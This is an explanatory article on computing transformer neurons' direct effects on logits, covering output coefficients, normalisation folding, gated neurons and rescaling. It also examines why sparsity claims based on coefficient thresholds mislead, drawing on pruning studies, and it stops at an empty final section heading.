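# Neuron Output Coefficients in Transformers: Direct Effects on Logits and Claims of Sparsity

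## How a neuron's direct effect on a logit is computed

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Much of the computation runs through small units called neurons, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of them. A neuron's output coefficient for a token is the amount the token's logit rises directly for each unit of the neuron's activity. One can calculate it from the model's weights.

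Output coefficients are popular because a single matrix multiplication gives them for every neuron in a layer and every token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text. Researchers rank neurons by their coefficients for a token, often find a few large values and many small ones, and conclude that only a few neurons matter for that token. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the coefficient measures and what it leaves out.

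### The parts of the network

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same from the first layer to the last. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and liken it to a communication channel, since the layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own.

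Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix to get one number per neuron, then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, or GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. Then it multiplies the resulting vector by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. A neuron here is one entry of the vector between the two matrices, after the nonlinear function, and its value on a given input is its activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so each MLP layer of GPT-2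 Small has 3,072 neurons.

The nonlinear function is also the reason for studying neurons one at a time, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Without a nonlinear function between the two matrices, one could rotate the hidden vector, undo the rotation in the second matrix and get the same output, so the individual entries would have no special significance. Because the function acts on each entry separately, such a rotation would generally change the output. Neurons are therefore better candidates for interpretation than arbitrary directions, though any particular neuron may still have no clear meaning.

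After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. The matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary token (50,257 in GPT-2). The logit of token t is the dot product of its vector, uₜ, with the normalised stream. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities.

### From activations to logits

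Leave the normalisation aside for a moment. Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i on input x, and let wᵢ be the neuron's output vector, the part of the output matrix that this neuron multiplies. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector. So the output of an MLP layer with n neurons is

MLP(x) = a₁(x) w₁ + a₂(x) w₂ + … + aₙ(x) wₙ,

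plus, in some models, a constant bias that belongs to no neuron. Training fixes the vectors wᵢ. Only the activations change from one input to the next, so a neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line and varies only in how far.

The final residual stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding, the outputs of all the attention heads and the outputs of all the MLP layers. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The logit of token t therefore splits into separate terms:

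zₜ = (terms from everything else) + a₁(x) c₁ + a₂(x) c₂ + … + aₙ(x) cₙ, where cᵢ = wᵢ · uₜ.

Here cᵢ is the neuron's output coefficient, which depends only on the model. The product aᵢ(x) cᵢ is the neuron's contribution, which also depends on the input x.

*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in language models, states this result as a theorem: contributions are strictly additive, with no interaction between neurons. The proof is correct for the formula it starts from, which omits the final normalisation. But the sum describes a single run, with every activation fixed at the value it took in that run. It does not imply that deleting a neuron in an early layer would lower the logit by exactly that neuron's contribution, because later layers would receive an altered stream and compute something else. An undated note titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises this objection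 to loose claims about linearity in transformers. It argues that layers add their outputs to the stream, but what a later layer adds depends nonlinearly on what earlier layers added.

An output coefficient thus captures a neuron's direct effect, the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later layer. The last MLP layer has no later layer after it, and Elhage and colleagues single it out as the place where the map from neurons to logits is always "a simple linear function". For earlier neurons, the coefficient describes only one of several routes to the logits. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into a small programming language, gives an example of an MLP whose output affects the prediction through an attention head in a later layer. The appropriate calculation there multiplies the MLP's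 output by that head's matrix and then by the unembedding. Multiplying by the unembedding alone would pick up a side effect and invite an illusory interpretation.

The framework of Elhage and colleagues covers both calculations. When one part of the network writes to the residual stream and another reads from it, the "virtual weight" between them is the product of the matrices along the path. An output coefficient is the virtual weight between a neuron and a logit.

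### Why the target should be a difference

A single logit is a poor quantity to explain, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. If every logit rises by k, each exponential and their sum are multiplied by exp(k), and the factor cancels. A neuron that adds 10 to all 50,257 logits therefore has a large coefficient for every token but doesn't affect the prediction.

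Subtracting the logit of a rival token r removes the shared amount, and the difference zₜ − zᵣ equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. The output coefficient for the difference is wᵢ · (uₜ − uᵣ). Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, calculated contributions of this kind in GPT-2 for pairs of words that differ in grammatical number. On the sentence opening "William described this", one neuron raises the logit of "movie" relative to that of "movies", and averaged over a set of similar sentences it favours singular nouns after "this" or "that". The measured effect depends partly on the choice of pair, because a neuron that promotes every word to do with cinema would raise both logits, and most of its effect would cancel.

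The drawback of a logit difference is that it depends on the rival token chosen. A neuron may raise the logit of "movie" relative to "movies" but not relative to "film". When there is no obvious rival, researchers centre the coefficients over the vocabulary by subtracting the neuron's average coefficient across all tokens from each of its coefficients. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every uₜ has the same effect, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this routinely before any analysis in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. A centred coefficient compares a token with the average of the vocabulary. That average gives equal weight to thousands of tokens with no chance of coming next, so a sensible rival, if there is one, is usually a better comparison. Centring does not change logit differences.

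### A worked example

In a simple example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The direction for the logit difference, A minus B, is (1, −1). Four neurons write to the stream, with no other terms and no normalisation.

| Neuron | Output vector | Coefficient for A minus B | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
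| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The coefficient of neuron 4, for instance, is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5. The contributions add up to 2.7. Computing the logits from the residual stream gives the same difference, since the four weighted output vectors sum to (18.7, 16) and the logits are therefore 18.7 and 16. This difference gives token A a probability of about 94%.

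Neuron 1 has the largest coefficient, twenty times the size of neuron 2's, which is the second smallest of the four. Yet neuron 2 contributes 3.0 to the total of 2.7, and the other three together contribute −0.3. Deleting neuron 1 would lower the probability of A from 94% to 92%, while deleting neuron 2 would lower it to 43% and change the prediction. The activations are contrived, but the definition of a coefficient allows them, because the output weights carry no information about how strongly a neuron fires or on which inputs.

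Coefficients for a single logit can mislead. Neuron 3 has the longest output vector and adds 15 to the logit of A, far more than the other three neurons combined, so it ranks first by coefficient for A. But it also adds 15 to the logit of B, so it does not affect the choice between them. Neuron 4 has a coefficient of 0.5 for A and so seems to raise A relative to B, but it raises B twice as much. Centring corrects both errors. With only two tokens, the centred coefficients for A are 1, 0.05, 0 and −0.25, half the coefficients for the difference between the logits.

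### The final normalisation

Real models normalise the residual stream x before unembedding it. LayerNorm, one such normalisation, subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation s(x), multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division by s(x), which depends on the input, can be folded into the unembedding in advance.

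Consider the gain first. Multiplying an entry of the stream by its gain and then by the matching entry of uₜ gives the same product as multiplying uₜ by the gain beforehand. Subtracting the mean is also a fixed linear operation (it removes the part of the stream that lies along the vector of all ones), so one can apply it to the unembedding vector instead. Call the vector that results from both steps vₜ. The bias contributes a constant that depends on the token and not on the input. What remains is

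zₜ = (vₜ · x) / s(x) + constant,

with x now standing for the final residual stream. Interpretability researchers call this step folding. The coefficient to calculate is then wᵢ · vₜ, or wᵢ · (vₜ − vᵣ) for a difference.

Folding can change the coefficients a good deal. Suppose the model in the example had a gain of 0.5 on the first dimension and 2 on the second, with no mean subtraction. The direction (1, −1) would become (0.5, −2), and the four coefficients would be 1, 0.05, −4.5 and −1.75. Neuron 3, irrelevant before, would have the largest coefficient in magnitude. A researcher who multiplies the raw output matrix by the raw unembedding leaves out the gain, and may rank the neurons incorrectly for the trained model.

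LayerNorm subtracts the mean over the dimensions of the residual stream. This is separate from the centring over the vocabulary that the softmax function motivates, although the two look alike in code and often appear next to each other. Many newer models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In these models, only the gain needs to be folded in.

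The divisor s(x) cannot be folded into the weights because it changes with every input. Elhage and colleagues fold everything else and treat the divisor as a variable reweighting of the terms. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, likewise includes a prompt-dependent normalisation factor when it maps the output of attention heads to logits. On one input and at one position, all contributions share the same divisor, so dividing by it does not change their order or relative sizes. In the example with RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the divisor is 17.4, so the difference of 2.7 shrinks to about 0.16, and each neuron's share of it stays the same. Comparisons between inputs are less reliable because the same activation moves the logits less when the residual stream vector has a larger norm. Splitting a logit in this way is known as direct logit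 attribution. It holds the divisor at its value on the given run, an approximation that fails badly for certain neurons.

### Reading the table by neuron or by token

The coefficients of one MLP layer form a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the table has 3,072 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 154 million entries. The entries are far from independent, because each is a dot product of two 768-dimensional vectors.

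Researchers usually try to work out what a neuron is for by reading along its row to find the tokens it favours. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the convention that the tokens with the highest values are those the neuron promotes most, and the tokens with the lowest values are those it suppresses most. The paper also measures the kurtosis of the rows, which is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest. Earlier researchers had identified a set of neurons that each encode a single concept. The median neuron in this set had a kurtosis at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B, an open model of similar size. A peaked row is therefore some evidence that a neuron has one coherent function.

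Each column shows which neurons favour one token, or one token over another if the column holds differences. Claims that few neurons matter for a prediction are about columns, so peaked rows do not support them. Suppose every neuron in a layer promotes the token "the" and has no effect on any other token. Each row then has a single large entry, but every entry in the column for "the" is large.

### Gated neurons

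In a model with ReLU, activations are never negative, so a neuron's contribution to a logit has the same sign as its coefficient. GELU activations can be slightly negative, down to about −0.17, but the rule still holds for any strongly active neuron. The rule does not hold in most recent open models, which use a different MLP design.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe these gated layers in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Each neuron has two input vectors, and the model takes the dot product of each with the normalised residual stream. It passes one result (the gate value) through a function such as Swish, which resembles GELU, and multiplies the output by the other result (the ungated value). Llama and OLMo use this arrangement under the name SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use a close variant, GeGLU. Because the ungated value can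 be positive or negative, the activation can be large in either direction. If the gate value is 3 and the ungated value is −2, the activation is about 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7. A neuron with a coefficient of 0.5 for some token then lowers that token's logit by about 2.9. A weakly negative gate value reverses the activation's sign, because Swish dips slightly below zero before it levels off.

Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both a gated neuron's ungated input vector and its output vector leaves its behavior unchanged, because the two changes cancel. However, all of its output coefficients change sign. The sign of a coefficient alone is therefore an arbitrary result of training in a gated model. When its activation is negative, a gated neuron suppresses the tokens it is listed as "promoting". A ranking of neurons for a token must use the absolute values of their coefficients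 unless it takes the activations into account.

### History and names

The calculation grew out of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there, and treats the result as a provisional prediction. A year later, Elhage and colleagues built on the same linear structure but argued that the residual stream is not the fundamental object to study. Because the stream is a sum of the outputs of many heads and neurons, they preferred to multiply out the weights and see how each part connects to the logits. Around the same time, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a memory in which each neuron's input weights are a key that detects a pattern and its output vector is the value that the key retrieves. According to the primer by Ferrando and colleagues,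 a 2022 paper by Geva's group used this decomposition to compute each neuron's contribution to a logit. Both ideas are still in use. For example, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for locating and editing facts in language models, presents them together as its technical background.

Evidence on the logit lens gives some reason for caution about the token lists of neurons far from the output. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a lens with a trained correction for each layer does. If the unembedding cannot yet decode the residual stream in early layers, the token lists of neurons in those layers may be equally uninformative.

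Researchers have not settled on terminology. "Neuron-logit map" usually means all or part of the table of coefficients. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which examines small networks trained on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups, defines such a map from a chosen set of neurons to the logits. Some researchers call a single entry an effective weight, but Stolfo and colleagues use "effective weights" for an input matrix after folding. "Logit attribution" is the term most likely to mislead. Stolfo and colleagues use it for the projection of a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary, without the activation, whereas the primer includes the activation in a neuron's direct logit attribution. In the example above, neuron 1 has the highest attribution under the first definition and neuron 2 has the highest under the second.

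## Why many coefficients are small, and what a threshold does to them

This literature uses "sparse" in three senses when describing a mechanism. Finding that only a handful of neurons have coefficients above some cutoff bears directly on only one of them.

### Three kinds of sparsity

A layer has coefficient sparsity for a given logit difference if most of its neurons have output coefficients near zero. It has activation sparsity if most of its neurons are inactive or nearly inactive on any one input. A behaviour has circuit sparsity if a small set of neurons reproduces it when the researcher ablates all the others, that is, replaces their activations with zero, their averages or their values on another input. Coefficient sparsity depends only on the weights. Activation sparsity also depends on the inputs, and circuit sparsity depends on both and on what the rest of the network does with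 the neurons' outputs.

None of the three implies another, as some artificial layers show. Each of these layers is the last MLP layer in its network, with the final normalisation held fixed.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each with a coefficient of 1, and each fires on only one of 100 kinds of input, with ten neurons for each kind. Only 1% of the neurons are active on any input, so the layer has activation sparsity. But no coefficient is small, and deleting the ten neurons for one kind of input destroys the behaviour on that kind, so no small set of neurons can produce the behaviour on all inputs.

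In the next example, all 1,000 neurons fire on every input. Ten have a coefficient of 1. The other 990 form pairs. The two neurons in each pair always have equal activations, and their coefficients are 1 and −1, so their contributions to the logit difference cancel. Deleting all 990 neurons therefore leaves the logit difference unchanged. The behaviour has circuit sparsity even though every neuron fires and no coefficient is near zero.

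Suppose ten neurons have a coefficient of 0.5, 1,000 neurons have a coefficient of 0.01, and all 1,010 have an activation of 1 whenever the behaviour occurs. Almost all the coefficients are small, but every neuron is active on those inputs, and the 1,000 neurons with small coefficients together contribute two thirds of the logit difference.

Activation sparsity is easy to measure where neurons produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model with eight billion parameters whose neurons square the output of a ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, the proportion rose from about 50% early in training to 82%. Training explicitly for sparsity can increase the proportion of zeros further. The models in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) averaged fewer than 30 non-zero activations per layer, though the number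 varied widely between layers.

Gated neurons seldom produce exact zeros, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) introduced them artificially in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. In each activation vector, they kept just enough of the largest entries to make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They then measured the highest share of zeros at which the model retained 99% of its accuracy. This share was generally higher for larger models, but it depended heavily on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually denoising it, the share ranged from 51% on one set of commonsense questions to 83% on another.

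Each of these percentages is for a single input, and different inputs use different neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues found that even within one generated text, the neurons LLaDA-8B needed overlapped less and less with those it had needed at the start. So a model can leave most of its neurons unused at every step and still need nearly all of them across many inputs. At the extreme, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that activate only at the first few positions of a text. Such a neuron may have the largest coefficient in its layer and still contribute nothing to nearly all predictions.

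### Reasons for a small coefficient

The simplest reason for a small coefficient is that the neuron mainly affects other tokens. We would not expect a neuron that promotes the names of chemical elements to favour "movie" over "movies". For a last-layer neuron whose activations are not huge, a small coefficient is good evidence that the neuron has little effect on this choice.

A neuron may also have a small coefficient because it affects the logits through later layers, while the coefficient measures only its direct effect. Ablating such a neuron may change the prediction completely. Neurons in earlier layers have more opportunities to act indirectly because more layers follow them.

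Lastly, a neuron may write to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to only small changes in every logit. Such a neuron can still affect the output through the final normalisation, because increasing the residual stream's norm shrinks all the other contributions.

The neuron's row of the coefficient table helps to distinguish these cases. If the row has large entries for other tokens, the neuron's role is probably to change those tokens' logits. If the whole row is small relative to the length of the output vector, the neuron probably acts through later layers or the normalisation. A threshold can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the column for the chosen token, where the neuron's coefficient is small in all of them.

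### Small coefficients without any structure

A column can have mostly small coefficients even if none of these explanations applies. Suppose that every entry in a layer's output vectors were drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let v be the direction for the chosen logit difference, with the normalisation included. Each neuron's coefficient wᵢ · v is then a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so the coefficients are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

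Most draws from a Gaussian lie near the centre. If the coefficients of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small were drawn from a Gaussian centred at zero, the largest in absolute value would be about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, since a single draw has a chance of roughly 1 in 3,072 of lying farther out. In absolute value, about 53% of the coefficients would be below a fifth of this maximum (0.72 standard deviations), and about 93% would be below half of it (1.8 standard deviations). A researcher could therefore truthfully report that 93% of the neurons have less than half the coefficient of the strongest one, even if the layer had learned nothing.

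The neurons below the cutoff are not negligible either. In a Gaussian distribution centered at zero, values more than t standard deviations from zero account for a fraction exp(−t²/2) of the total absolute value. For t = 1.8 this is about 20%, so the 93% of neurons that the cutoff removes account for the other 80%.

Three further properties of the baseline affect how one should read a threshold:

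- A cutoff relative to the maximum removes a larger share of a wider layer, because the maximum of more draws is larger. A fifth of the maximum removes about 39% of 100 neurons and 56% of 10,000, with the same distribution in both cases.
- Output vectors of unequal length make the column look sparser. If half of the 3,072 neurons had output vectors three times as long as the rest, about 73% of the coefficients would fall below a fifth of the maximum, though no neuron would have any special relation to the chosen tokens.
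- An absolute cutoff, such as 0.05, means different things for different pairs of tokens. If two tokens have similar unembedding vectors, their difference v is short and every coefficient shrinks with it.

Although real output vectors are not independent Gaussians, the baseline helps identify unusually large coefficients. The chance that at least one of 3,072 Gaussian coefficients lies beyond six standard deviations is less than 1 in 100,000, so a coefficient at ten standard deviations needs an explanation. The cosine between the output vector and v gives a similar check. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with v is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, and the best-aligned of 3,072 random vectors would reach only about 0.13. A cosine of 0.5 would be strong evidence that training had aligned the neuron with v. Comparing the histogram of coefficients with histograms for unrelated token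 pairs in the same layer helps account for unequal vector lengths and for directions that many neurons share. An outlier is evidence of alignment, but the neuron's effect also depends on its activations.

### The scale of a coefficient is arbitrary

Even a large outlier may reflect only the arbitrary scale of the neuron's activation. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number s, its activation is multiplied by s on every input, because ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z). If we also divide its output vector by s, the product of activation and output vector doesn't change, so the network computes the same function. But the neuron's coefficient for every token has been divided by s.

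Suppose neurons 1 and 2 from the previous section's worked example use ReLU, and we rescale neuron 1 with s = 20 and neuron 2 with s = 1/20.

| | Coefficient before | Activation before | Coefficient after | Activation after | Contribution, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The two coefficients have changed places. A cutoff at 1 would keep neuron 1 in the original network and neuron 2 in the rescaled one, even though the two networks behave identically. One can choose s separately for each neuron to put the non-zero coefficients of a column in any order, make them all equal in size, or push all but one below a given cutoff. Rescaling preserves only each coefficient's sign and whether it is exactly zero.

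Rescaling multiplies a neuron's whole row by the same factor, so the order of tokens within the row and the row's kurtosis stay the same. It therefore doesn't affect the usual method of working out a neuron's function from its top tokens. But it can change comparisons down a column, between different neurons' coefficients for the same token, and claims of coefficient sparsity depend on those comparisons.

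*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists which parts of a transformer allow this exchange. It is exact for a SwiGLU layer but uses a different pair of weights. It multiplies the input vector for the ungated value by s, divides the output vector by s and leaves the gate unchanged. Multiplying the gate's input vector instead would change the function, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because Swish(sz) does not equal s Swish(z). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the rule for any invertible diagonal matrix, so s can be negative in gated layers. Gerstner and Schütze's sign flip is the case s = −1, so in a gated model the exchange can change the coefficients' signs as well as their sizes.

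For GELU, which GPT-2 uses, the exchange is only approximate. Scaling up, with s above 1, makes the neuron behave more like a ReLU and changes its output, in the original units, by at most 0.17. Scaling down can change the output more, because GELU is nearly linear close to zero. With s = 1/20, a neuron whose input is −3 would go from an output of almost zero to about −1.3. The swap in the table would therefore alter a GELU network. This limits how far neurons can be rescaled, but the coefficients still aren't comparable, because trained GELU neurons may differ widely in how strongly they fire.

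The practical effect depends on how unbalanced real models are. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, found unequal scales in paired weight matrices of all eight public models examined, but factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance them. A factor of 20 is therefore an illustration, larger than one should expect from ordinary training, although single neurons could be more unbalanced than whole matrices. Some compression tools also deliberately rescale weights before rounding them to fewer bits, and a downloaded model may already have been rescaled this way.

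Rescaling can seriously affect decisions based on these numbers. Kim rewrote a film review classifier in a rescaled form with identical predictions, ranked the attention heads in each form by the size of their gradients, and removed 22 heads from each. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. Kim tested the gradients of attention heads, but a neuron's output coefficient is also a kind of gradient. Multiplying the coefficient by the neuron's activation gives its contribution, which does not depend on the scale.

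In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) applied random factors between 0.01 and 100 to the 256 hidden units just before the output of a small image classifier, and compared which half of the units a ranking kept before and after. With a ranking by weight magnitude, the two sets had an overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) of 0.359, barely above the 0.333 for random choice. A ranking by activation variance times the squared length of the output weights kept exactly the same units. For one logit difference, the corresponding score is |cᵢ| times the standard deviation of aᵢ(x), which measures how much the neuron's contribution varies from input to input.

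### What the small terms add up to

Using contributions solves the problem of scale, but a threshold on them can still remove many small contributions that add up to a large effect. In the earlier example, 1,000 neurons contribute 0.01 each and ten contribute 0.5 each. The small contributions add up to 10 and the large ones to 5, for a total of 15. A cutoff at 0.05 removes 99% of the neurons and two thirds of the logit difference.

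If the sizes stay the same but each of the 1,000 small contributions has a random sign, their sum is typically about 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.3 in either direction. The total is close to 5, and the cutoff changes it by about 6%. A histogram of absolute contributions looks identical in the two layers, so it can't show whether the discarded neurons matter. Adding up the discarded contributions with their signs does show this for the direct effect on that input.

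Both situations are plausible. Neurons that have nothing to do with the choice between two tokens should have coefficients with random signs, while neurons that share a task should have consistent ones. Training can spread one algorithm over many neurons, as in small networks that learn modular addition.

Whether losing two thirds of a logit difference counts as a failure depends on the measure. If nothing else affects the two tokens, a difference of 15 and a difference of 5 both give the favoured token a probability above 99%, so accuracy would not change. If the rest of the network contributes −8, the difference falls from 7 to −3 and the prediction flips.

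### Measures of concentration

Instead of choosing a cutoff, one can summarise how concentrated the contributions are in a single number. Write qᵢ for the contribution of neuron i. The participation ratio is

PR = (|q₁| + … + |qₙ|)² / (q₁² + … + qₙ²).

If k neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, PR equals k, so it serves as an effective number of neurons. A common variant replaces each |qᵢ| with qᵢ², which gives the largest values more weight. Another option is to find the smallest number of neurons that make up at least 90% of the total absolute contribution.

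*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria. Only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met all six. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one value makes up the whole total. The Hoyer measure came second. For a fixed number of neurons, it is the participation ratio converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table below applies these measures to the layer with 1,010 neurons and to 3,072 Gaussian values.

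| Measure | 1,000 values of 0.01 and ten of 0.5 | 3,072 Gaussian values |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons below a fifth of the maximum | 99% | 53% |
| Participation ratio, absolute values | 87 neurons (9%) | about 1,960 neurons (64%) |
| Participation ratio, squares | 11 neurons (1%) | about 1,020 neurons (33%) |
| Neurons needed for 90% of the absolute total | 860 (85%) | about 1,990 (65%) |
| Gini index | 0.32 | 0.41 |
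| Hoyer measure | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The artificial layer is far more concentrated than Gaussian noise by the cutoff, the participation ratios and the Hoyer measure, but less concentrated by the Gini index and the 90% count. Squaring makes ten large values dominate a thousand small ones, whereas the Gini index and the 90% count include in full the two thirds of the total that lies in the small values. A report that "about 11 neurons" carry an effect may therefore be true only of the squared values. Giving the small contributions random signs would not change any of these numbers, and all of them depend on the coefficients' arbitrary scale if one applies them to coefficients instead of contributions.

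A more direct measure is performance against the number of neurons kept. One ranks the neurons, keeps the top k, ablates the rest and plots the logit difference or accuracy as k grows. The result takes account of signs, later layers and normalisation, so this measure is the one to use for claims about circuit sparsity. It gives only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed, because a better ranking might reach the same performance with fewer. The curve also depends on how the neurons are ablated. If a neuron always contributes 3.0 to the logit difference, replacing its activation with zero removes that contribution, while replacing it with its average changes nothing.

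Such a curve needs a random ranking for comparison. Asiaee removed up to three quarters of the hidden neurons in the last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer with an accuracy of 84.6%. Before any retraining, accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 84.6% whether the neurons were chosen by activation variance, by weight magnitude or at random. If the experiment had included only the magnitude ranking, one might have concluded that this ranking identified the quarter of the neurons that matters.

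### Evidence from pruning

Research on pruning, which shrinks models by setting weights to zero, has tested at large scale whether small numbers in a weight matrix are unimportant. The traditional method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, show its weakness with a two-input unit, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, say w₁, even if x₁ is so much larger than x₂ that w₁x₁ makes up most of the output. This matters in practice because some features in large language models are about 100 times the typical size.

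The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input over a small sample of text, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. In an MLP layer's output matrix, the inputs are the neurons' activations, so the score accounts for activation size, roughly as a contribution does when it multiplies a coefficient by an activation. When half the weights were removed without retraining, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-65B's fell from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda and to 62.7% with magnitude pruning.

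Later work has mostly confirmed that including activations helps. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning. The paper describes Wanda as better across all its models, but its results for Gemma 3 1B contradict this. At 20% sparsity, perplexity was 94 with magnitude pruning and 286 with Wanda, and magnitude pruning remained better up to 40%.

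*STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, 2025) shows that Wanda's score, which multiplies |w| by the norm of the activation, is optimal when inputs average zero, but neuron activations generally do not. If a neuron's activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ, removing a weight w takes away a constant μw and a varying part of size σ|w|, and a bias can restore only the constant. The better score is therefore σ|w|, which also passed Asiaee's rescaling test. When only the MLP output matrices of LLaMA-7B were pruned, switching to this score lowered perplexity slightly at 50% sparsity, from 5.99 to 5.97, and more at 90%, from 44.4 to 37.1.

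Other extensions, such as *Wanda++* (2025), add gradients to the score to account for what happens after the pruned matrix. Scoring each weight alone also ignores interactions between weights. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) scored the query and key weights of attention heads using information from each other, and at 50% sparsity this cut the error in the quantity they form together by 60% on average. The benefit to the whole model varied between models, so even an accurate account of a local effect did not reliably predict the effect on the final output.

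*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to elaborate scores. They pruned models using different scores, then adjusted the remaining weights, a block at a time, to reproduce the original activations. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the adjustment raised accuracy from 51.1% to 69.0% with magnitude pruning and from 69.3% to 69.9% with Wanda. In the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, a gap of about four points remained. This suggests that the choice of score matters little for compressing large models. It doesn't show that ranking by magnitude describes the trained model well, because the adjusted weights compensate for what the pruning removed. The results before adjustment are the relevant ones for learning which neurons a model uses.

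*Effective Model Pruning* (2025) attributes the failures of magnitude pruning to the fixed 50% target rather than the score. When the method set the amount of pruning itself, it removed about 37% of the weights on average and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original, but removing fewer weights would improve accuracy with almost any score.

Pruning experiments also suggest that small weights can matter together, as small terms can in a sum. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023), models could lose the smallest 10–15% of their weights with little harm on easy tasks, but the damage grew steadily with task difficulty. Pruning with Wanda produced a similar pattern. A test on easy tasks alone would have made those weights look useless. Large weights, meanwhile, may have little effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found models in which zeroing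 the largest-magnitude weights had no effect, although the same operation crippled OLMo-1B, whose largest weights were smaller than those of one of the unaffected models.

The pruning experiments test the inference at issue here, that a small number in a matrix indicates an unimportant part of the model. Without further adjustment, that inference failed most often when the score left out the activations. The parallel with output coefficients is imperfect, because pruning removes single weights and is tested on general performance, whereas a coefficient summarises a whole output vector and concerns one choice between tokens. Pruning virtual weights would be a closer match.

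## A two-class toy transformer: four neurons out of 1,024

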